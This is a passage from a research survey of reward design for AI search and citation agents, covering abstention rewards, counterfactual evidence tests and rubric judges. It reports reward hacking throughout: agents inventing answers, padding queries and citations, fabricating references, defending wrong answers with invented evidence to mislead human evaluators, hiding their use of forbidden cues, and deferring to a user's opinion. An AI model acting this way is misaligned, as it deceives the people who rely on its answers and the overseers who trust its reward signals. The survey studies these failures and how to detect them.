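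| Earlier success rate (p) | Reward for declining, γ = 1 | Reward for declining, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

If the agent's chance of success still equals p, answering is worthwhile when p is above 50 per cent for γ = 1, and above about 25 per cent for γ = 0.2. The researchers instead compare p^γ with 1 − p^γ, which would put the second threshold near 3 per cent. But γ doesn't change the reward for a right answer, so the expected reward for answering is p rather than p^γ.

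A second adjustment keeps the overall rate of declining near a target, which is the average of 1 − p^γ over the batch. If the agent declines too often, the reward for declining falls towards −1, and if it declines too rarely, the reward rises towards 1. Suppose the target is 20 per cent and the basic reward for a question is 0.13. If the agent declines 60 per cent of the time, the reward drops to −0.44, so even an answer that is certain to be wrong scores better. If it declines 10 per cent of the time, the reward rises to 0.56. The break-even point therefore moves during training, and the agent sometimes scores higher by inventing an answer than by admitting that it has none.

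The agent also earns a reward for its citations. The training data list the facts needed to answer each question, and a judge model counts how many of them the cited documents contain. This share is the coverage score. The judge also assigns a redundancy penalty of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on the proportion of citations that are irrelevant or repeat each other, so that the agent doesn't cite everything it retrieves. Each score is standardized within the group before the three are combined:

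advantage = 2 × answer score + 3 × coverage − 1 × redundancy

Coverage has the largest weight, and wrong answers can earn it. In a group of two rollouts equally free of redundant citations, if the right answer covers none of the needed facts and the wrong one covers all of them, the right answer gets an advantage of 2 − 3 = −1 and the wrong one gets +1. As with Huang and colleagues' evidence coverage, though, a page that supports only the agent's own wrong answer doesn't count towards coverage. Zhang and colleagues never trained an agent without the citation reward, so its contribution to their results is unknown.

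The main results come from agents that first learned to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. The figures are percentages, averaged over three sets of questions that take several linked facts to answer.

| Reward for declining | Right | Declined | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 | 55.9 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 27.3 | 64.9 |
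| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9 | 33.8 | 19.3 | 70.8 |
| Variable, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 15.9 | 73.8 |
| Variable, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 19.2 | 27.9 | 66.2 |

With γ at 0.2, the agent gave 15.7 percentage points fewer wrong answers and 2.3 points fewer right ones. It was wrong about as often as the agent with a fixed reward of 0.2, but right 4.1 points more often. The variable reward also prevented the collapse in the agent trained without the imitation stage, which declined 24.6 per cent of questions and answered 45.9 per cent correctly.

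Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had a much less predictable effect. When these questions made up 30 per cent of the data, the agent without the imitation stage declined to answer 52 per cent of the test questions, while the agent with it declined 2 per cent.

The agent can decline less often on a dataset where it makes more mistakes. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three datasets, the best version declined 14 per cent of questions and got 47 per cent wrong. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it declined 34 per cent and got 15 per cent wrong. The variable reward improves the overall balance between answering and declining, but a user can't assume that an answer is reliable just because the agent chose to give it.

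Zhang and colleagues also warn that setting the reward by past success could make access to information less equal. Models tend to contain less information about minority cultures and underrepresented groups, so an agent trained this way may learn to decline questions about them more often.

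## Can a reward test whether the cited evidence was used?

The judge that scores coverage in *To Answer or to Abstain* counts how many of the needed facts the cited documents contain. An agent that got those facts from the documents scores the same as one that already had them and then found documents to match. The same is true of any checker that only compares claims with passages.

Whether an agent used the evidence it cites often doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to verify a claim, because the reader can open the page and check. It matters more when the agent's memory is out of date or one-sided. Suppose an agent remembers who ran a company two years ago and cites an old page that names the same person. The page supports the claim, but an agent working from current pages would have noticed that someone else now runs the company. On a disputed medical question, an agent that starts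 from a remembered conclusion can usually find a study that supports it.

### Taking the evidence away

A counterfactual test can detect, in some cases, whether a model used the evidence it cites. The test compares the model's answers, or its confidence in them, when the evidence is present and when it is removed or altered. Wallat and colleagues propose such a test as a necessary condition for a faithful citation. If the relevant information in the cited document changes, the model should either make a different statement or reach the same one from another source, such as a second document or its memory.

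Suppose a reward measures how much a passage raises the probability a model gives to the right answer. If the probability is 0.3 without the passage and 0.8 with it, the passage influenced the model and the reward is 0.5. On another question, the probability might be 0.95 both times. The reward is then zero, even if the passage fully supports the answer and a judge would give the citation full marks.

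A difference of zero doesn't prove that the model ignored the passage. It may have taken the answer from the passage in the first run and from memory in the second. The test is therefore better at showing that evidence mattered than at showing that it didn't.

### Information gain

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, use this kind of test to reward search queries. They measure how much a search raises the policy's probability of giving the reference answer, compared with reading random documents:

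information gain = log P(reference answer, given the real results) − average log P(reference answer, given random results)

The logarithms are natural, and averaging them over the answer's tokens makes long and short answers comparable. If the probability is 0.3 with random results and 0.8 with the real ones, the gain is 0.98. If it is 0.95 with both, the gain is zero. The random results come from three searches for other questions in the same training batch. Everything earlier in the rollout stays the same, so the gain measures what this search added to what the agent had already found.

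Liang and colleagues then adjust the gain. They set values between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero, multiply the remaining negative values by 0.1 and compress values above 3. The result changes the advantage of the query's text only:

query's advantage = rollout's advantage + 0.3 × adjusted gain ÷ length of query

The gain doesn't depend on the agent's own answer, so a good query earns credit even when every attempt at a question fails. Every attempt failed for about 58 per cent of questions in the first training step and 10 per cent in the last.

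The researchers added this credit to an existing method, AutoRefine, which rewards the answer's F1 and checks whether the agent's notes on its search results contain the reference answer. Over three training runs, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 43.0 per cent exact match on seven question sets with the credit and 40.5 per cent without it. The improvement was 2.1 to 3.5 points across four model sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

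The choice of comparison documents turned out to be crucial:

| What replaces the real results | Average exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| Random documents | 43.0 |
| The lowest-ranked results for the same query | 41.4 |
| Nothing | 40.3 |
| (No information-gain credit) | 40.3 |

Comparing the retrieved documents with an empty space removed the whole benefit. Liang and colleagues explain that deleting documents also shortens the text, which changes the model's probabilities for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The lowest-ranked documents are a weaker control because they are still partly about the right topic.

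### Useful evidence that the agent doesn't use

Information gain measures whether a page could help the model reach the reference answer, not whether the agent used it. In one rollout, the agent had to name the director of the film that won the 1994 Academy Award for Best Picture. Its first search returned a page that named Robert Zemeckis as the director of *Forrest Gump*, which gave an information gain of 1.58. The agent searched again and answered "Wendy Finerman", the film's producer, but still received credit for the first query. The calculation doesn't include citations, so this reward can't teach an agent to cite honestly.

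If the model can already answer the question, the search usually earns no extra credit. When the model's probability per token is above about 0.61 with random documents, even complete certainty would raise the logarithm by less than 0.5, so the adjustment sets the gain to zero. Liang and colleagues ignore these small gains because they can be misleading. When the model looked up the year the Eiffel Tower was completed, the results mentioned both 1887 and 1889, and its probability for the correct year, 1889, fell from about 0.84 to 0.66. Without the adjustment, a sensible query would have lost credit. But an agent that looks up a fact to confirm what it remembers also gets no credit from this part of the reward.

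In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that rewarding an agent for finding useful evidence does not always make its answers depend more on that evidence. They trained agents with several rewards, including IGPO, an earlier method that also rewards increases in the probability of the reference answer. They then changed the fact containing the answer in the retrieved text and measured how often each agent kept its original answer, counting only cases where it had searched and answered correctly. On Natural Questions, a 3-billion-parameter IGPO agent was more accurate than their version of Search-R1 (41.4 per cent compared with 35.2), but it kept its original answer slightly more often after the change (5.6 per cent compared with 4.9).

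### Rewarding dependence

Cheng and colleagues designed their own reward around two counterfactual tests. One deletes the search results, keeps the agent's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. The other asks the model the question without search. Because running both tests on every rollout would be slow, the researchers run them on a separate set of 300 questions and train two small predictors to estimate the outcomes from the policy's internal activations. A right answer after a search then earns:

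1 + weight × predicted dependence × predicted need to search − a charge for searching more than once

A right answer without a search earns 1 plus a bonus that rises with the model's predicted ability to answer from memory. Every wrong answer earns less than every right one.

With this reward, the 3-billion-parameter agent kept its answer despite the altered fact in 3.4 per cent of cases, and its accuracy on Natural Questions was 45.3 per cent. It searched 2.1 times per question, compared with 3.3 for Search-R1. Its advantage over an agent trained with GPT-5 as the judge of its evidence was much smaller in an audit of 600 questions, where 36.0 per cent of its answers were right and supported, compared with 35.5 per cent for the other agent. That difference is well within the margin of error, so an agent that depends more on the evidence doesn't necessarily give the reader better-supported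 answers.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, apply the test to citations. Their model reads a long text and cites particular sentences for each statement it writes. The reward is:

log P(statement, given only the cited sentences) − log P(statement, given everything except the cited sentences)

The reward is high if the cited sentences alone are enough to produce the statement and removing them makes the statement unlikely. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to prefer the citation with the highest reward among several that software generated for each statement. Its average citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.9 per cent. GPT-4o computed that score by judging whether the cited sentences supported the statements, so the improvement doesn't show that the citations more faithfully reflect the evidence the model used.

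The statement stays fixed while the citations vary, so this reward teaches the model to cite the text its statement depends on, but not to depend on the text more. If the model has memorized a fact, removing any sentence makes little difference, so the reward barely distinguishes good citations from bad ones.

*Proof-of-Use* (2025) corrupts the cited evidence and rewards the agent if it then reports less confidence that the evidence is helpful. This measures use of the evidence only indirectly, since an agent could learn to rate corrupted passages as unhelpful and still answer from memory.

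Khan and Bhuyan propose turning their planting probe into a penalty, so that a rollout would lose points if its citation moved to the passage with the planted words. The penalty needs no judge model, but they haven't trained an agent with it. It would discourage choosing citations by matching words, although an agent that answered from memory and then reliably picked the supporting passage would still pass.

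### Rewarding an accurate explanation

A designer could instead let the model rely on anything and reward it for accurately reporting what it used. A search agent trained this way might report that it remembered an answer and looked up a page afterwards. Two methods come close to this, though neither has been tried on search agents.

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model mathematics problems and a set of solutions that included the correct one, but told it not to use the solutions. When a reward model chose the best of 16 responses, accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 per cent, while the share of responses that admitted using the solutions fell from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent. The reward model was given only the text of the responses, so it favoured right answers that concealed how Llama had found them.

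To fix this, the researchers run the problem again with the needed solution replaced by an unrelated one. If the answer changes, software adds a note to the original response that the model used the solution, and the reward model scores the result. A stricter version adds the note only if the original answer was right and the new one is wrong. The researchers also tested the method on sentences with a missing pronoun, where the cue was a stereotype about a profession. The table shows the percentage of responses in which the cue apparently determined the answer but the explanation didn't mention it.

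| Training | Mathematics | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward model | 27.2 | 20.8 |
| Admission added if the answer changes | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| Admission added under the stricter rule | 23.6 | 12.3 |

The method clearly helped with pronouns, but in mathematics only the stricter version helped, and only slightly. Software adds the admission even if the model has already made one, so an honest explanation has no built-in advantage over a dishonest one. The method mainly pushes the model to stop using the forbidden cue. Ferreira and colleagues also had to know in advance which cue to remove.

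Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward the explanation itself. They add a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, to a question and record the model's reasoning. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first would have answered without the cue. The reasoning earns credit if the prediction is right, so it has to show accurately whether the cue influenced the answer.

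On one set of logic problems, the second model detected 87 per cent of influenced answers, up from 12 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. A user's opinion could still change the trained model's answer. When asked whether eating a husband's doughnut was wrong, the model wrote that most people would say yes but that it would adjust to the user's opinion, and answered no.

The benefit was much narrower than these figures suggest. When the test switched to a related question instead of removing a cue, predictions improved by only about 2 points, and on two of four datasets the reasoning wasn't responsible for the improvement. Training on one kind of change didn't help with the other. Cues against an answer also remained hard to detect. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that a related reward, a bonus for decisions that depend on the model's reasoning, failed to increase that dependence. The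 measured dependence was 0.080 after training and 0.126 for the original model, and the paper treats the two as comparable.

### Costs and new kinds of gaming

Counterfactual tests need extra model runs. In Liang and colleagues' work, these made training steps only 6.4 per cent longer because the model just had to score a short reference answer. But a report with 40 claims could need a separate test for each claim, and the planting penalty would require the agent to write its answer again. Predictors like those in *Search-G1* avoid most of these runs but become less accurate as the policy changes. After 150 updates, the original dependence predictor for the smaller agent scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, while one that the researchers kept retraining scored 0.88.

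Models have gamed these rewards in several ways in experiments. When Liang and colleagues stopped dividing the gain by the query's length, the agent wrote abnormally long queries to collect more credit. When they applied negative gains at full strength, it cut its searches from about 1.85 per question towards 1, and exact match fell to 39.1 per cent. In *SelfCite*, the highest-scoring citations tended to be slightly longer. When a model was trained on them without a correction, its citations grew from 84 to 153 tokens on average, and precision on one question set fell from 77.9 to 62.9 per cent. Chuang and colleagues prevented most of this by padding the rejected examples too. Similarly, without the estimate of whether a search was necessary, the smaller agent in *Search-G1* searched 3.1 times per question instead of 2.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA, and was less accurate.

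Rewarding answers that depend on the cited evidence could teach an agent to avoid corroborating its sources, though none of these experiments shows an agent learning to do so. If two pages state the same fact, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither seems to matter. One of Liang and colleagues' examples shows a milder form of this effect. The first search found the name of a psychologist's father and had a gain of 1.52, while the second, which confirmed the name, had a gain of only 0.74.

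A policy might also learn to recognize the test, for example by changing its answer whenever a passage looks damaged. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) guards against this in its evaluation, but not in its training. Some of its edits remove or change the needed fact, so the answer should change. Others only reword the passage, and an agent that changes its answer after every edit fails on these.

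Even this safeguard wouldn't catch an agent that believes everything it reads. If someone changes Marie Curie's birthplace to Kraków on a page, an agent that repeats the error passes a test of dependence, while one that doubts the page and keeps "Warsaw" fails. *Search-G1* rewards dependence only when the answer is right, which penalizes blind trust if the training pages contain errors, but that penalty would rarely apply on a mostly accurate copy of Wikipedia. It is still unknown whether such training makes agents more gullible, because the altered-fact test counts abandoning a correct answer as a success.

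## How do models satisfy an evidence checker without better evidence?

Most evidence rewards include no counterfactual test. They rely on a checker that reads the answer and, at best, its sources. A policy can raise its score by learning what the checker misses, as policies did with step graders in mathematics. This is easier when the checker verifies less. The simplest checkers only count citations. Others grade the content too leniently, or grade it well against a list of criteria that omits something important.

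The most detailed studies of these failures tested models that mostly answered medical, scientific or legal questions without searching. None used search agents, so the results show how checkers fail but not how often search agents exploit those failures.

### Counting citations

A checker that only counts citations gives an invented reference as much credit as a real one. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs that ordinary training had taught models to exploit this. Naboulsi preregistered the study, fixing the predictions and analysis before querying any model. Its 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. A third call for well-known works, a third for real but rarely cited ones, and a third for works that don't exist, so any citation given in answer to these is false.

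The twelve models came from three families, each at four stages of training. The first stage is the base model, which has only learned to predict text. The later stages, called post-training, teach it to imitate good answers, then to produce answers that people or other models prefer. The final stage uses reinforcement learning in two of the families. Each model answered every question under several prompts, including a neutral one and one that asked for at least two citations. The table shows the estimated percentage of responses with at least one fabricated citation.

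| Models | Neutral prompt | Citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.04 | 0.77 | −8.3 |
| Post-trained | 34.18 | 73.70 | +39.5 |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. Length doesn't explain the rise, because a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning citations produced 28 points less fabrication in the post-trained models. The rate fell in the base models because most of them stopped citing when asked to cite, so the fall isn't a sign of honesty. When Naboulsi added three more models, the difference was still 41.5 points, but the only base model among them, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a post-trained one, with its rate rising from 47.8 to 71.7 per cent.

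To test whether a careless reward would favour such answers, Naboulsi trained a small preference model on surface features alone: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author names and venues looked. It had no information about whether the cited works existed. It preferred a post-trained model's answer to the base model's 86 per cent of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 51.6 per cent, and 856 of those 904 pairs were ties. The preference was therefore almost entirely due to the number of citations rather than how convincing they looked. This preference model is a stand-in, though, and the models in the study were not trained with it.

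The main prediction failed. Naboulsi reasoned that a model that invents references only because it can't recall real ones should treat obscure works and non-existent ones alike. If rewards had encouraged fabrication, it should have increased most steeply on questions about obscure works, where a real reference exists but the model is unlikely to have memorized it. Fabrication on those questions rose from 4.8 per cent in the base models to 56.7 per cent at the final stage, but not significantly more steeply than on questions about well-known works. The study had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with twelve models, and an 83 per cent chance with fifteen. With fifteen, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

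Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is a possible but unproven explanation. A model that has learned to follow instructions but can't look up references will also invent them when asked for two. The timing fits this rival explanation, because most of the rise had already happened by the imitation stage, which uses no reward. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same model with different rewards. The exact fabrication rates are also uncertain, because in a sample Naboulsi labelled by hand, the automated check found 78 per cent of the fabricated citations, and about a fifth of the citations it flagged were real.

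Software can easily catch a search agent citing sources it never retrieved by checking each citation against the agent's retrievals, as it does for DR Tulu. Judging whether a real source supports the claim is much harder.

### A judge that accepts too much

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens when the judge makes mistakes. Each of their medical and science questions came with a rubric of weighted criteria, such as stating a particular fact or advising the reader to see a doctor. A judge model decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO in each field, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus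 4.6) graded the same answers, but its grades did not affect the reward.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. They then calculated:

exploitation rate = weight of newly accepted criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly accepted criteria

If the judge newly accepts 20 equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject 8 of them, the rate is 40 per cent. The measure is conservative because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if any panel member accepts it.

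| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training (medicine / science) | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 76% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% / 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same rise in medicine under the weak judge, so training a larger model doesn't avoid the problem.

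A rising rate isn't conclusive by itself, because when real improvement slows, mistakes make up more of the new credit even if the judge makes no more of them than before. But the other measurements support the same conclusion. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by doctors, the model's score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent by step 200, then slipped to 27.7 by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score reached 31.9 and ended at 31.6. Training with the weak judge therefore helped the model at first, but later training undid about a fifth of the gain.

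The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria by the type of mistake. Three types covered almost all of them, and each could also occur when a judge compares a citation with a claim:

- In 36 per cent of cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole. For example, a claim says that Marie Curie won prizes in physics and chemistry, but the cited page mentions only the physics prize.
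- In 35 per cent, the judge filled in something unstated. A claim gives Curie's birthplace as Warsaw, but the page says only that she went to school there.
- In 29 per cent, the judge matched too loosely. A claim says that Curie discovered radium in 1898, but the page is about the medical uses of radium.

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same. A better judge therefore gives models fewer chances to exploit the same kinds of mistakes. Designers can remove some of those chances by writing the criteria differently. For example, CaRR's single-fact criteria have fewer parts for a judge to overlook, and its check on names leaves the judge less to fill in.

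### People with three minutes

Human judges can also be too lenient, especially when they are short of time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model that imitated human judgements. After training, 35 people each had three minutes per question to read the argument, consult the story and decide which answer was right. In a programming version, students had ten minutes to check a piece of code.

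| Task | Evaluators' errors before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Stories, general-purpose reward model | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| Programming | 31.3 | 45.7 |

In the first row, evaluators accepted 41.0 per cent of wrong answers before the models were trained and 65.1 per cent afterwards, more than if they had tossed a coin. Across the three experiments, their approval rose by 6 to 14 points while the models' accuracy barely changed. The evaluators' comments help explain the rise, as they describe trained models defending wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence from the story.

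Other researchers often cited this as proof that ordinary training on human approval teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that reading in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* After examining the code, they concluded that serious bugs had made the set-up unrealistic and unusually easy to game. During training, the software cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, so the model usually couldn't have known the answer. The reward model didn't receive the story at all, so it couldn't check whether a quotation was invented.

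When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with the full text and a newer model, accuracy rose along with the reward. They didn't repeat the human evaluation. When they cut the stories again, the newer model was much less accurate than with the full text, but its accuracy still didn't fall as the reward rose during training, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. The original study's first author replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real evaluators rarely have time to check a long source.

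The dispute weakens the claim that standard training misleads people, but the original result still shows what can happen when a checker rewards arguments about a source without reading it. The judges in DR Tulu and CaRR at least receive the retrieved text.

### Good judging, incomplete criteria

A judge can grade every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when it graded with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when it compared them without the rubric. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

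| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is an imbalance in the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms of a disease, made up 90.2 per cent of the weight. Only 8.6 per cent went to criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted material. Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should include, but they can't list every false, misleading or irrelevant thing a model might add. Adding a paragraph may therefore raise an answer's score and will rarely lower it.

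The model's behaviour fits this explanation. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The share of inclusion criteria it met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of avoidance criteria fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The researchers also compared answers to the same question from different points in training. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria contained more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims was about the same. So the errors seem to have increased mainly because the model said more. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't train a model on a more balanced rubric.

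The preference for the untrained model also depends on how the panel judged. When it judged without the rubric, its instructions were to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several mistakes. The researchers had checked the panel against human experts on single criteria, but not on whole answers. The result was the opposite on HealthBench, where the trained model scored about 10 points higher, but three-quarters of the weight in that benchmark's criteria also rewards answers for what they include. It remains unclear which model's answers a doctor or patient would prefer.

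A citation reward can have the same imbalance. Under DR Tulu's, for example, an agent loses nothing by leaving out contrary studies.

### Better judges and earlier stopping

The stronger judge reduced the damage but did not prevent it. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared all four training runs without the rubric, the overall rating in medicine had fallen by 0.95 points with the stronger judge, compared with 2.26 with the weaker one. In science, it had fallen by 0.31 points with the stronger judge, compared with 1.65. A better judge also costs more each time it grades an attempt.

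A cheaper option is to stop training before the policy gets worse, which requires a warning that doesn't come from the flawed judge. The researchers propose the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sample ten answers to each of 300 questions, and calculate how probable those answers would be if the same model hadn't seen the rubric:

gap = average log P(answer, given the question) − average log P(answer, given the question and the rubric)

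The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model starts to write without the rubric what it would write if it could see it. Answers written with the rubric in view are a good target by the panel's standards. In medicine, even the untrained model scored 75 per cent when it could see the rubric, while under the weak judge the trained models never passed 40 per cent without it.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's. Under the weak judge, the training reward rose almost to the end, so it gave no reason to stop. However, the gap doesn't measure anything the rubric omits. If the rubric encourages long answers, a model that learns to write them unprompted will look as if it is improving.

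### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) changed the reward instead, removing a random part of the rubric at each training step. They grade all attempts at the same question on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. They suggest that a fixed rubric is easy to exploit because the same shortcut earns credit at every step. For example, if one criterion rewards good organization, a policy can open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the content.

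They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to different questions. The table gives the stronger judge's percentage scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
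| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, a model trained without dropout and stopped near its peak would have been much better than one trained to the end with dropout, though a designer would need a reliable way to tell when the peak had come. Dropping about 60 per cent of the criteria was worse than dropping none, perhaps because too few remained to cover what makes an answer good.

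The gains in science, which ranged from 2.1 to 7.0 points across three model sizes, are more convincing than those in medicine, which ranged from 0 to 3.0. Yang and colleagues ran most settings only once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50 per cent dropout twice. It scored 26.2 late in the first run and 23.1 late in the second, compared with 23.2 without dropout, so the largest medical gain disappeared when they repeated the run.

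Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50 per cent chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and kept or dropped each group as a unit. This raised the late scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points in their six main comparisons. The 2.8-point gain again came from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, but in the earlier pair of runs with that model, grouping lowered the score by 1.1 points.

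They also tested a method with the opposite effect, which gives more weight to criteria that only some attempts meet. Its late score in medicine was 27.0, lower than with no remedy. A plausible reason is that this method concentrates training on criteria the policy is just learning to exploit.

The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models met fewer than 1 per cent of the science test's citation criteria, with or without dropout. To use dropout with CaRR's chain of facts, a designer would have to drop facts after tracing the chain, because removing the fact that contains the answer beforehand would disconnect all the others.

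### Detecting gaming during training

A detector is hard to test when nobody knows exactly when gaming began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) solves this with CHERRL, a testbed in which the researchers plant the judge's weakness themselves. One judge grades the answer normally. A second adds 0.5 to the reward if the answer has a chosen feature, which may be certain words, a particular format, a blessing or self-praise. Since the researchers know both scores, they can see when the policy starts to exploit the bonus.

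A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the planted preference in six of eight settings, which covered health questions and instruction-following. When the planted preference was for self-praise, the model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 per cent before training to 36.1 per cent after it. Normal training raised the score to 47.4 per cent.

Gaming began between steps 68 and 478. On both kinds of task, it began latest for self-praise, the feature least associated with good answers early in training. When a feature often accompanies good answers, ordinary training makes it more common, so the policy encounters the bonus sooner. By that logic, a judge's preference for long reference lists would be easy to discover, because well-researched answers tend to have them.

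The researchers then built a detector, a language-model agent that reads the training logs. It receives the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what the policy is exploiting, measures how common that feature is and narrows down when it began to increase sharply. The best version dated the onset to within 20 steps on average over the six runs. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, was off by 33 to 70 steps, depending on the model behind it. Simpler monitors that checked each step separately missed the gaming in three of the six runs.

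The agent reports gaming but doesn't correct the reward. All six runs contained gaming, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted preference to find, whereas an ordinary judge may have several that overlap.

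## Can a checker's weaknesses be measured before training?

CHERRL could identify when gaming began because it deliberately planted the judge's weakness. Normally nobody knows the true quality of each answer, so a rising reward may mean that the evidence has improved or that the policy has learned what the checker wrongly accepts. A stronger judge or human review of a sample can help distinguish the two, but both also make mistakes.

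One early solution was to use an artificial stand-in for the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated one large reward model as the "gold" standard and trained other reward models to imitate its judgements. When they optimized a policy against one of these trained models, that model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. But the gold standard was also a learned model, so its score could not show whether an answer was correct.

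In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a task for which a program can calculate the true score exactly. They measured the weaknesses of several checkers, trained models against each one, and compared the resulting damage with the measurements.

### Reasons that a program can check

The task uses access policies, which are sets of rules for whether an AI agent may take an action such as sending a file. They are called rulebooks here because "policy" already means the model in training. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. There are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to apply the rulebook to all of them. The model receives a request, the rulebook and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining which facts led to the decision.

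Suppose a small rulebook has two rules and allows everything else. The first is a simplified version of a rule from the study.

1. Block the request if it would email credentials, such as passwords, to a public website.
2. Block the request if it contains personal data and the user has a previous violation.

An intern who hasn't logged in asks the agent to email a file to a public website. The file contains passwords and personal data, the intern has a previous violation, and the stated purpose is a backup. The case contains eight facts: the tool, destination, credentials, personal data, violation, role, login status and purpose. The rulebook blocks the request.

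A minimal sufficient reason is a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, but no longer does if any fact is removed from the set. This request has two such sets. The first is the email tool, the public destination and the credentials, and the second is the personal data and the previous violation. The role, login status and purpose are in neither set.

The true score depends on two quantities:

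precision = cited facts that belong to any minimal sufficient reason ÷ all cited facts

recall = the largest share of any one minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites

The score is the F1 of the two, minus deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision. Arunkumar and colleagues call it faithfulness, but it measures whether the cited facts determined the rulebook's decision, not whether the model relied on them. It is therefore closer to a measure of support that penalizes padding than to a measure of citation faithfulness.

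The table compares the true score with three simpler checkers. The answer-only checker checks only whether the decision is right. The sufficiency checker calculates how often the rulebook would still block the request if the cited facts stayed fixed and the others varied (the figures assume two equally likely values for each fact). The recall-only checker leaves out precision.

| Facts cited | Precision | Recall | True score | Answer-only | Sufficiency | Recall-only |
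|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, destination, credentials | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Destination, credentials | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
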